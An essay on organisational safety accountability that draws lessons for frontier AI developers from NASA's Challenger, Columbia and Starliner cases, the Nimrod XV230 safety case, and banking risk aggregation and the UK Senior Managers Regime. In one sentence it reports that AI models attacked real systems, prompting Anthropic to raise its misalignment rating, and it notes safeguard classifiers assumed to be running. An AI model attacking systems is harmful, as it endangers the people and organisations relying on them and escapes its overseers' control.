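Feynman argued that NASA had better evidence in its near failures. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, on several flights before one failed on Challenger. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a "safety factor" of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that NASA did not understand them.

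### What the Columbia board found

Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA still had "no one office or person in Program management" responsible for an integrated risk assessment above the subsystem level. It added that such an assessment would have given "a comprehensive picture of total program risks".

The board traced this to how NASA had divided the work. One safety manager oversaw safety under the main operating contract, while a division chief at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on its safety performance. The contractor, United Space Alliance, had delegated hazard analysis to Boeing. From 2001, the programme no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole Shuttle, so Boeing analysed only individual subsystems. NASA had an Integration Office, but the Orbiter Office, whose managers outranked their counterparts in integration,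 handled many integration tasks.

NASA had people responsible for approving Shuttle flights, but nobody responsible for combining the subsystem analyses into a total risk estimate. The programme manager was responsible for the Shuttle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) includes a chart with a limited 1998 assessment that put the Shuttle's risk at 1 in 234 flights. Calculating this total did not make anyone responsible for keeping it complete and using it afterwards.

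### How the foam passed between organisations

Insulating foam regularly fell off the external tank and hit the orbiter. The tank and the orbiter belonged to different projects, so neither project's analysis could describe the whole hazard.

In the late 1990s, NASA staff working on the Shuttle's external tank stopped using Freon to apply its foam, as a federal directive required. More debris then struck the orbiter, which carried the crew, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the total risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%.

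In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. At the next flight's readiness review, the tank's project manager restated earlier assessments of foam loss, and the reviewers accepted them. Nobody raised the incident at Columbia's review. Over 22 years, managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, because each level shortens and simplifies it.

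Foam struck Columbia's wing during its launch on January 16, 2003. A Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the orbiter in space, but managers refused, so the team had to prove there was a danger without the best way of seeing it. Boeing engineers in Houston estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for. Boeing had recently moved this work from California, and nobody consulted the more experienced team there. NASA had predicted in an assessment that the move would raise the risk.

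The assessment team's briefing took 40 minutes. The managers running the mission heard its findings in a three-minute item and never received the worried emails that engineers at two NASA centres had written. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the orbiter broke up.

A figure for the average flight could not have revealed the hole in that wing. The board also blamed budget cuts, schedule pressure and a culture that discouraged dissent, any of which could have kept a good estimate from helping. The better argument for an integrated assessment is that someone compiling it would have had to ask, years earlier, what the tank's foam could do to the wing. NASA later ranked the Shuttle's dangers as they stood without the improvements it made after Columbia, and debris during ascent came first, at about 1 in 250 flights.

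### Calculating the risk in hindsight

By its 129th flight, the Shuttle had a full probabilistic risk assessment. The programme's safety office managed the work, and nearly 200 engineers, astronauts and others contributed. Hamlin and colleagues put the risk of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 85 flights, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The record was two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. Small meteoroids and orbital debris were now the largest source of risk, at 31% of the total. The model left out spacewalks, payloads and work on the ground.

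Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, then used this model to recalculate the risk per flight at significant points in the Shuttle's history, based on the Shuttle as it was at each point and what NASA had learned since. Orr (2015), citing the study, gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last, in 2011. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, but fell in steps after the accidents, once NASA knew what to fix.

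The early figure of 1 in 12 per flight may be somewhat too high, since it implies about a 12% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. NASA may have been lucky, or a model built after two accidents may give their causes too much weight.

John Shannon, then the Shuttle's programme manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", as collectSPACE reported. Benjamin and colleagues tested a similar claim by rerunning the retrospective calculation with the much lower current figures for debris and booster failure in place of the early ones, as if neither accident had revealed those dangers. They concluded that just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown.

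Shannon was therefore right that NASA could not have known the true figure. But even a fifth of the retrospective risk is around 1 in 50 or 1 in 60, more than a thousand times management's 1 in 100,000. An assessment that missed the main danger to Challenger would still have shown that management's figure was far too low. It might not have settled the argument, since earlier analyses on the same chart range from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, and someone would have had to choose between them.

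### The missing failure history in AI

AI developers could not repeat most of this work. The range safety officer could count 121 failures, and the Shuttle's analysts had two losses and three decades of component data. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check an estimate against. They may also replace their best model within months, whereas the Shuttle kept the same basic design for 30 years. Their safeguards also face attackers who look for the weakest one, while the foam that hit the Shuttle's wing struck by chance.

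A failure history also helps engineers estimate the risk from routes to harm that nobody listed. Benjamin and colleagues compared the total early risk of several rockets with the part that came from known causes. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which reused proven technology, the total and the known part were about equal. Space engineers can use such ratios to add a margin for unknown risks. An AI developer could use one too, but has no evidence that its own ratio falls in that range.

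Near failures are the closest substitute. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after models attacked real systems, treating the surprise as a warning, much as Feynman thought NASA should have treated the eroded seals.

The organisational parallel does not depend on failure rates. An AI company can also approve a list of individually acceptable risks without estimating their total, and an evaluator's doubts can be understated by the time they reach the chief executive.

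### Independent technical authority

The Columbia board wanted to take decisions about safety requirements away from managers who also had to meet budgets and launch dates. It proposed an independent technical authority that would set the requirements, decide on any waivers, and have equal standing with the programme manager. The board's models included the US Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes, where managers cannot relax a requirement unless the people who own it approve.

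The Navy's submarine programme sets firm requirements, grants few waivers and has a separate organisation check compliance, instead of calculating the probability of an accident. Keeping exceptions rare is another way to limit total risk, but it depends on requirements that engineers know to be sufficient, and frontier AI does not have these yet.

NASA adopted a version of the idea and now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health outside the programmes' chain of command. Under its rules, a programme manager formally accepts a residual safety risk, the technical authorities must concur, and the people who will bear the risk must consent. The consent condition has no equivalent at an AI company, because the people at risk are the public.

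### Starliner and the question of who accepted the risk

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in June 2024, tested these arrangements. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and it temporarily lost full control. Four recovered, and the capsule docked. NASA later brought it back empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. An independent team investigated, and NASA (2026) released the team's report on February 19.

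The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts that tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might overheat beyond their qualified limits, and that thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA still formally accepted the risk for the crewed flight, "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". The investigators concluded that this had misrepresented how severe the risk was, so the formal acceptance was based on a wrong component estimate. According to The Spokesman-Review, NASA's outside safety panel had earlier found it unclear how the decision was made to waive a failure-tolerance requirement for some thrusters.

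In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026), NASA's administrator, acknowledged the agency's part in the overall risk: "We accepted the vehicle. We launched the crew." He did not name the person who had accepted the vehicle. He added that NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to certify the capsule with confidence, and that the agency's wish to keep two companies flying astronauts had influenced discussions of risk.

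Once the capsule was in trouble, NASA did not declare a mishap, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme at first investigated itself. The safety panel's 2025 report, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, found that this left staff unsure who owned the risk and who could decide, which the panel called "a diffusion of safety accountability". Some staff felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same reversal.

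In the end, NASA brought Starliner back without a crew. During the return, another thruster failed, leaving one control axis with no backup. The investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew. Despite the shouting in meetings and the pressure to vindicate Starliner, someone with authority had judged the return too risky for astronauts.

Isaacman has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, and promised "leadership accountability". He took office in December 2025, well after the decisions, and gave few specifics when reporters asked what this would mean. In June 2026, Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reported that the next flight, without a crew, still had no firm date because work on the propulsion system was unfinished.

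## Nimrod XV230: a safety case divided among three organisations

Before the Columbia accident, NASA had no single analysis of everything that could destroy a Shuttle. Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned one, called a safety case, for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. The ministry's project team completed it in 2005. A year later, a Nimrod exploded in flight because of a fire hazard that was in the safety case and that the team had rated "Tolerable".

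Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated for two years at the Defence Secretary's request and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) lists twelve parallels with the organisational causes of the Columbia accident, including outsourcing, budget cuts and a habit of treating warning signs as normal.

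### The fire

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over southern Afghanistan. The crew received warnings of fire and smoke within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

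*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, where a hot-air pipe ignited it. The next most likely source of the fuel was a leaking coupling. The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the pipe in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

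Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator after the accident. According to its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had broken, and that the valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it both worked as designed. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, call an unsafe interaction between neighbouring systems a zonal hazard and class it as a form of common cause failure. Different engineers could have checked the Nimrod's fuel system and its air pipes, and both could have been satisfied.

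### How the hazard got through

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Three organisations shared the work on the Nimrod's safety case, which had begun the year before. The fire hazard around the pipe was H73 on their list.

| Organisation | Its job | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers | Identify and assess the hazards (phases 1 and 2) | Left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified" |
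| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Check the work as independent adviser | Signed it off without reading any of BAE's reports |
| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Manage and accept the work, then settle the remaining hazards (phase 3) | Accepted BAE's work without reading it carefully, then rated H73 "Tolerable" |

BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. These groups overlap, since H73 was in both. For many of the unfinished hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that someone do further work. Yet at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the task was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately not disclosed how much remained.

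His findings suggest how each organisation could think another had dealt with the problem. BAE could see an open hazard as work for its customer to finish. The project team had paid BAE to do the analysis and QinetiQ, as independent adviser, to check it, and had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed employee to the crucial meeting. That employee heard the same reassuring presentation as the project team, so QinetiQ's signature added almost no independent protection.

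All three organisations also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. This assumption was a common cause of their failures, since people who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to read a long report about its hazards.

BAE withheld information that the others needed, so diffused responsibility only partly explains the failure. The project team went back to the unfinished hazards after the handover and made a decision about H73, so that hazard was not lost between the organisations. Army Technology reported that the team's leader said the possibility of an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The decision therefore depended on a grade that was based on poor evidence.

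The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in that evidence:

- According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the area. It had neither.
- The hot-air pipe was supposedly in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
- Insulation supposedly kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside. The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others.
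- A fuel coupling would supposedly leak once in a million flying hours. Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight.

At one leak per million hours, the fleet would have needed to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks. If the figure described a single coupling, the discrepancy is smaller, because each aircraft had many couplings, but then someone needed to add up the leak rates of all the couplings before calling a leak improbable.

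People counted the missing fire suppression system as a safeguard without confirming that it was there, as Anthropic did with the classifiers it believed were protecting its feedback platforms. Someone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon, but nobody from RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

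In November 2004, while the work was still under way, part of the hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this further warning should have been a "wake up call". At the time, reorganisation and a target of cutting equipment support costs by 20% in five years were distracting the ministry. He considered these pressures a major cause of the accident, alongside the failings of the three organisations.

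In his summary, Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had overseen the cuts. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's account of the government's response, *New Air Safety Body To Be Launched*, mentions an RAF police investigation after the review named two serving officers. BAE replied to the review that the cause "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the safety case, because BAE had left the hazard unassessed whichever way the fuel reached the pipe.

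### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod's safety case was an extreme example of a general problem he called "paper safety". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats twelve criticisms of military safety cases from his review. Some concern presentation, such as length and obscure language. He says consultants padded their reports to justify the invoice and give them a "thud factor".

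Other criticisms concern the reasoning. People writing a safety case set out to show that an aircraft was safe, so they looked for supporting evidence instead of asking what could make it dangerous. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They described an old aircraft's original design instead of its condition after decades of wear. Auditors then checked whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was sound. People rarely consulted the finished document. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

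Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind everyone that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise risk case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. The services and the regulator would write the risk case themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also endorsed advice from safety engineers at the University of York to argue in a safety case that "the risks are controlled" and to point out where they are not.

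A single register lets one reader see every hazard, but it doesn't make anyone estimate their combined risk. Fixing that required making one person responsible for the whole aircraft.

### A named commander

Haddon-Cave found it hard to work out who was responsible for what under the old arrangements, which included a great many safety committees whose members found comfort in agreeing with one another. Many of his 84 recommendations called for clearer responsibility and simpler processes, and the government accepted almost all 84. In April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to regulate military flying independently of the people who do it.

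The other main change was the duty holder, a named commander who is personally answerable for risk to life and has authority to stop the flying. Atherton (2014), in slides from the MAA, describes three levels. A four-star officer is the senior duty holder, a two-star officer is the operating duty holder, and the commander of a station or force is the delivery duty holder. A senior operator and a chief air engineer advise each of them. All three bear "personal legal responsibility" for safe operation and must keep risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

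The operating duty holder also owns the aircraft's safety case under Military Aviation Authority (MAA) rules. Haddon-Cave had proposed that the regulator own it. Britain's arrangement seems better, because a regulator that owned the safety case would be inspecting its own work. It also makes one person responsible for both approving the safety case and answering for it, while engineers can still compile it. A chief executive who approves an AI release has similar authority, but is not overseen by an outside regulator with the MAA's powers and has no personal legal duty for the risk estimate.

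In civil aviation, no single organisation owns the whole safety case. The manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part. According to the Military Aviation Authority, this works because airlines fly in stable and well-understood conditions, whereas military aircraft do varied and often dangerous work. Dividing a safety case is riskier when conditions change and one organisation's assumptions can become false without the others noticing. This happened when crews began to use the Nimrod's hot pipe throughout a flight. Frontier AI is closer to military aviation than to civil aviation, so dividing its safety case carries more of this risk.

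### How duty holders have fared

Early accounts were favourable. Carr and Allan (2012), in *The Military Aviation Authority's Approach to Defence Aviation Risk Management*, wrote that risk to life was "now clearly owned by those responsible for the people at risk". The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) reported that its 2014 predecessor had called the MAA effective and was satisfied that the ministry had implemented the review's recommendations as intended. These findings mainly concern whether the new system exists and works as designed, and don't establish that it has reduced deaths.

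The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, reports in its manual that its audits found safety cases "poorly defined and, consequently, poorly understood", especially for new aircraft. Too often they contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim of safety. The duty holders were supposed to own the safety cases, but in practice the teams that buy and support equipment often ran them.

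The MAA commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and academics, which reported in 2016, seven years after the review. The researchers found that many safety cases kept individual equipment risks separate from "unified risk", which also includes matters such as training and procedures. The aircraft had named owners by then, but this separation made it difficult for many of those owners to trace how the equipment findings led to the overall judgement that flying was acceptable.

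Complaints that duty holders lack money or control have some support in these documents. An earlier report by the MAA External Audit Panel on progress in 2011 and 2012 found that duty holders understood risk to life, but that the MAA still needed to clarify how they shared responsibilities with the organisations supporting them. A commander who can ground an aircraft still depends on those organisations to redesign it. According to the regulator's manual, weak safety work during procurement often led to later restrictions on how the services could use an aircraft. The duty holder then inherits a problem from the people who controlled the design and the budget, and can only restrict flying, accept the risk or refer the decision upwards.

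DE&S, the ministry's procurement body, has since adopted duty holders for its own risky activities, with its chief executive as the senior duty holder (DE&S, 2024). This places the duty closer to the budget but doesn't give front-line commanders control over that budget.

The regulator's independence is also open to doubt. *The Military Aviation Authority*, a self-published critique, complains that most of its staff come from the RAF and consultancies, and few from the Navy, the Army or the civilian specialists who had warned of failings. The author claims to have supplied evidence to the review and has an obvious grievance, but the objection is reasonable, because regulators who come from the service they regulate may share its assumptions as well as its knowledge of the aircraft.

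Serious accidents have continued. A lecture published by HAW Hamburg (2025) discusses the death of Hawk pilot Sean Cunningham after an ejection seat component failed. One death can't show whether duty holders help, and fatal accidents are so rare that even a large improvement might take decades to appear in accident statistics. More useful evidence would be how often duty holders have stopped or restricted flying, how often they have asked for money to fix a hazard, and how often they were refused.

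### Was the method at fault?

Defenders of safety cases argue that the Nimrod accident shows their value. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that practice is mixed but relies on Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still uses them and attaches his list of shortcomings to its guidance for inspectors.

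A later episode supports this view. *Nimrods had ‘critical fault’*, a press report copied to an aviation forum, says that ministry inspectors checking BAE's safety case for the Nimrod's successor found a hot-air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, much like the hazard that had destroyed XV230. The ministry, as the customer, checked the contractor's work carefully, which the original project team had not done. But the inspectors already knew what had caused the earlier accident, so a similar hazard was fairly easy to find.

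It is hard to blame execution when the same faults keep recurring. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote them and that auditors chased paper trails. The MAA found some of the same faults after the Nimrod reforms. If ordinary organisations regularly do a task badly, its design may be part of the reason. A safety case starts from the conclusion its writers hope to reach, and the people who pay for it usually want that conclusion too.

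A different method would still have needed the same facts. Analysts who calculated the Nimrod's total risk by assuming one leak per million hours and counting on a fire suppression system that didn't exist would have got a reassuring number.

Neither side can settle this with the Nimrod alone, because nobody can rerun its history with a better safety case. *Safety Cases* (2020) proposes that researchers first establish what people need from a safety case, then work out how the practice is supposed to meet those needs, and finally measure whether it does. Researchers could test this directly by giving teams of engineers the same system with known hazards hidden in it. They would randomly assign some teams to write a safety case and others to do a conventional hazard analysis, with equal time and money, and count the hazards each group found. If the safety case teams found more on an ordinary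 budget, the defenders would be right. If they did better only with exceptional skill and supervision, the critics would have the better argument, since most organisations can't count on having either.

A 2025 draft rule from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) would have operating duty holders regularly use in-service safety data to check that the claims in their safety cases remain true. A duty holder who had done this for the Nimrod would have compared the claimed rate of one leak in a million flying hours with the one leak a fortnight recorded in service. If the MAA published how often such checks contradicted a claim, and whether anyone changed the aircraft or restricted its use in response, researchers could tell how many safety cases are still only paperwork exercises.

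## Banking: a duty to compute the total and a named person to answer for it

British banking regulators make named people answerable for risks, as the Ministry of Defence does with its duty holders. The largest banks have a separate duty to be able to add up their risks. Both duties grew out of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Many banks could not work out how much they stood to lose across all their divisions, and regulators struggled to show that any particular executive was responsible. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

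### What a bank must be able to total

Suppose three divisions of a bank deal with the same company. One has lent it £40 million, another holds £50 million of its bonds, and the third could lose £30 million on derivatives contracts with it. Each division is within its own limit of £50 million, but the bank could lose £120 million if the company fails. If the divisions record the company under different names, nobody may notice the total.

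According to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), many banks in the crisis could not combine such exposures quickly and accurately across business lines and legal entities. The committee is an international group of banking supervisors, and its principles, usually called BCBS 239, apply mainly to the world's most important banks. Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks and three are for supervisors. A bank should be able to:

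- total all its material exposures, including commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet, and break them down by business line, legal entity, type of asset, industry and region;
- define terms the same way throughout the bank, identify each customer consistently and check risk data against the accounts;
- produce the totals largely automatically, and fast enough for the risk in question;
- answer unexpected questions, such as how much it has lent to a given list of countries.

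The committee sets no single deadline in hours, because some exposures change faster than others. In a crisis, a bank may need some figures the same day.

The board and senior management must review and approve the bank's framework for combining risks, and independent staff must validate it. Senior managers must also understand what the totals leave out, and the board must know the limitations of the reports it receives. These duties mostly concern the process, and BCBS 239 doesn't require a specific executive to sign the total.

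Banks don't have to combine all their risks into one figure or express them in a common unit, so they can report loan losses and computer failures separately. The Basel Committee expects reports to contain more written interpretation as they move up the organisation, which leaves the board to judge how the different kinds of risk combine.

### Two banks out of 31

Banks that regulators had designated as globally important by 2012 had until January 2016 to comply. A year before the deadline, 14 of 31 banks expected to miss it, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2015). Later reports in the series, from 2017, 2020 and 2023, give the number that complied fully:

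| Date assessed | Banks fully compliant |
|---|---|
| January 2016 (the deadline) | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 |
| End of 2018 | 0 of 34 |
| June 2022 | 2 of 31 |

In 2022, no principle had been fully met by all 31 banks. Kutler (2026) confirms in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* that the count of two is still the latest. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has newer evidence but no comparable count. Its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) calls progress slow and reports no improvement in banks' average score over the previous year.

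The count of two fully compliant banks out of 31 understates how close the banks are to compliance, because full compliance requires the top rating on all eleven principles. Supervisors rate each principle from 1 to 4, and a 3 means that only minor work remains. The average rating was 3.17 in 2022, according to PwC's *BCBS veröffentlicht 7. Fortschrittsbericht zur Umsetzung von BCBS 239*. Supervisors have also become stricter, and the Basel Committee says closer analysis partly explains why the number of compliant banks fell from three to none.

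Still, the average had risen by only 0.03 in three years. The banks had also been too optimistic about their progress. In the 2020 report, 23 of them expected to comply fully by the end of that year.

The Basel Committee's main explanation is old computer systems that don't fit together, some of them acquired through mergers. Many repairs depend on other repairs, and several banks still lack a common set of definitions. But the committee also found that banks often underfunded this work and that boards and senior managers took too little ownership of it. Its latest statement, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), still lists fragmented responsibilities among the obstacles. The ECB's current strategy therefore started with the accountability of banks' management bodies before turning to data quality and computer systems.

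### A senior manager for each responsibility

Britain's Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016. It is part of the wider Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which also covers less senior staff. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave.

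The regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, and a bank must assign each one to a senior manager. A statement of responsibilities sets out what each manager answers for. The bank also keeps a map showing how its managers' responsibilities fit together, so that gaps are easier to see.

A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. If it breaks one, the regulator can fine the manager personally, but only by showing that the manager's conduct fell short of what was reasonable for someone in that job.

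### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, and TSB later decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to build and run the new platform. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers.

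Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his responsibilities at TSB included designing and managing the migration and overseeing SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as owner of the risk that "migration causes operational instability". This was close to an aggregate risk, since a failure in almost any part of the project could cause such instability.

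| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | The chief risk officer's report warned the board that TSB still could not see its full exposure through SABIS and its suppliers |
| January 2018 | TSB's risk oversight staff warned that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the project's own principles for limiting risk |
| April 5, 2018 | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident of being ready. It had confirmations from three of its four critical suppliers, and some tests were unfinished |
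| April 10 | The fourth confirmation arrived on the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
| April 17 | Abarca attested that SABIS was prepared |
| April 18 | The board considered a 972-page memo recommending the migration |
| April 20–22 | TSB migrated |

The data moved successfully, but customers had trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking. The problems affected all 550 branches and about 1.9 million customers. Going back to Lloyds' systems was practically impossible, and TSB took until December to resolve everything.

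The PRA's case against Abarca concerned the assurance from SABIS. SABIS's letter and the suppliers' confirmations partly described what they expected to happen rather than what they had finished, and all but one mentioned outstanding tasks or tests. SABIS completed its remaining tests by April 17, but Abarca never asked for an updated letter or further formal confirmation from the suppliers. He also didn't check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically.

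The board's papers did not include the letter, only one paragraph from Abarca, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board therefore relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its suppliers. Each extra signature made the assurance look stronger without adding evidence, much as QinetiQ's did on the Nimrod safety case.

Better checking might not have prevented the April failure, but TSB had a useful warning. It had moved a few services, such as its mobile app, to the new platform early, and each had problems. An October 2017 report that Abarca helped write traced some of these problems to faults that testing had missed, including configuration errors. Configuration was also one of the main causes of the April failure. The PRA thought TSB should have reassessed SABIS after the early problems.

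The PRA calculated the fine from Abarca's income in the last tax year before the migration:

15% × £777,357 ≈ £116,600, less 30% for settling early = £81,620

The PRA did not find that Abarca was dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he was instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

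The written responsibilities made it hard for Abarca to argue that SABIS was someone else's job. But the PRA penalised him for how he supervised a supplier, which was one component of the migration risk. It did not penalise him for misjudging the total, although he owned the whole risk on TSB's register. A regulator can more easily prove that a manager failed to check a letter than that the manager's overall judgement was unreasonable at the time.

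### Whether personal accountability works

The PRA's 2020 evaluation was favourable, but it relied heavily on the views of firms and senior managers, who have reason to speak well of a regime that their regulator runs. *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes*, written for financial firms in 2026, credits the regime with higher standards of governance and conduct but notes complaints about cost and administration, which is a common view. The regime's staggered start might provide better evidence. Banks joined in 2016 and some other financial firms in 2019, so researchers could compare how often serious failures occurred in the two groups between those dates, although their businesses differ.

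Critics say the regime encourages defensive paperwork, and TSB's migration gives them some support. Every executive who headed a business area had to attest that it was ready, and the attestations were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. TSB designed this process itself, but people who may have to answer for a decision have a reason to collect signatures. The reasonable-steps test should discourage this, since the PRA gave Abarca little credit for a signed confirmation that he hadn't questioned.

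Critics also complain that regulators have brought few cases against senior managers. That could mean that the threat of a fine works or that managers don't take it seriously, and we can't tell which from the number of cases. The TSB fine came five years after the failure and amounted to about a tenth of one year's income, which seems a weak deterrent for a well-paid executive. Damage to a manager's reputation may be a stronger deterrent.

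Personal liability could plausibly also put good candidates off senior posts, especially where the manager depends on suppliers or budgets that someone else controls. Resignations and unfilled vacancies would be weak evidence of this unless they were more common than in similar jobs outside the regime.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators consulted on changes in July 2025, and in April 2026 the regulators published their first set of final rules, which Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes* describes as relatively incremental. For example, when someone fills a senior post temporarily, the bank used to have 12 weeks to obtain the regulator's approval. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and the person can stay in the post until the regulator decides. According to HFW (2026), the conduct rules for senior managers apply to that person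 in the meantime, so someone is still accountable for the job.

The second set of changes needs new legislation. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* reports that a bill announced in May 2026 aims to cut the regime's overall burden by 50%. The government also plans to reduce the number of posts that need advance approval and remove the legal requirements for statements of responsibilities, according to Mondaq's *Streamlining senior manager accountability*. The FCA expected to consult on its part of these changes before the end of 2026.

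Simpler forms would probably do little harm, but changing the statements needs more care because the PRA used Abarca's to establish what he was responsible for. The legal change may make little difference if the regulators' new rules still require a clear written record of who is responsible for what. Without that requirement, a manager could more easily argue after a failure that the job belonged to a colleague.

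### Why AI risk is harder to total

An exposure is an amount of money under a contract. The bank in the opening example can add its three exposures because they are all in pounds, and it can check the result against its accounts. The Basel Committee can therefore tell banks to use expert judgement in place of complete data only in exceptional cases. An AI developer has no accounts that record the ways its model might help someone build a weapon, so it bases much of its estimate on expert judgement.

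But adding up exposures is only part of estimating risk. The £120 million is what the bank could lose if the company fails, and the bank has to estimate separately how likely that is. Banks base that estimate on long records of past defaults, and can still be badly wrong. A bank that had added up its mortgages perfectly in 2007 could have greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default. Its board would at least have known from the total how much money depended on that estimate.

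AI developers can count the channels through which people reach a model, the users on each channel, and the safeguards running there, much as banks count exposures. Most developers are also much younger than the big banks and have fewer old systems to reconcile. Banking supervisors sometimes test a bank by requesting particular totals at short notice. A regulator could test an AI developer in the same way, by asking which safeguards were running on each channel that day.
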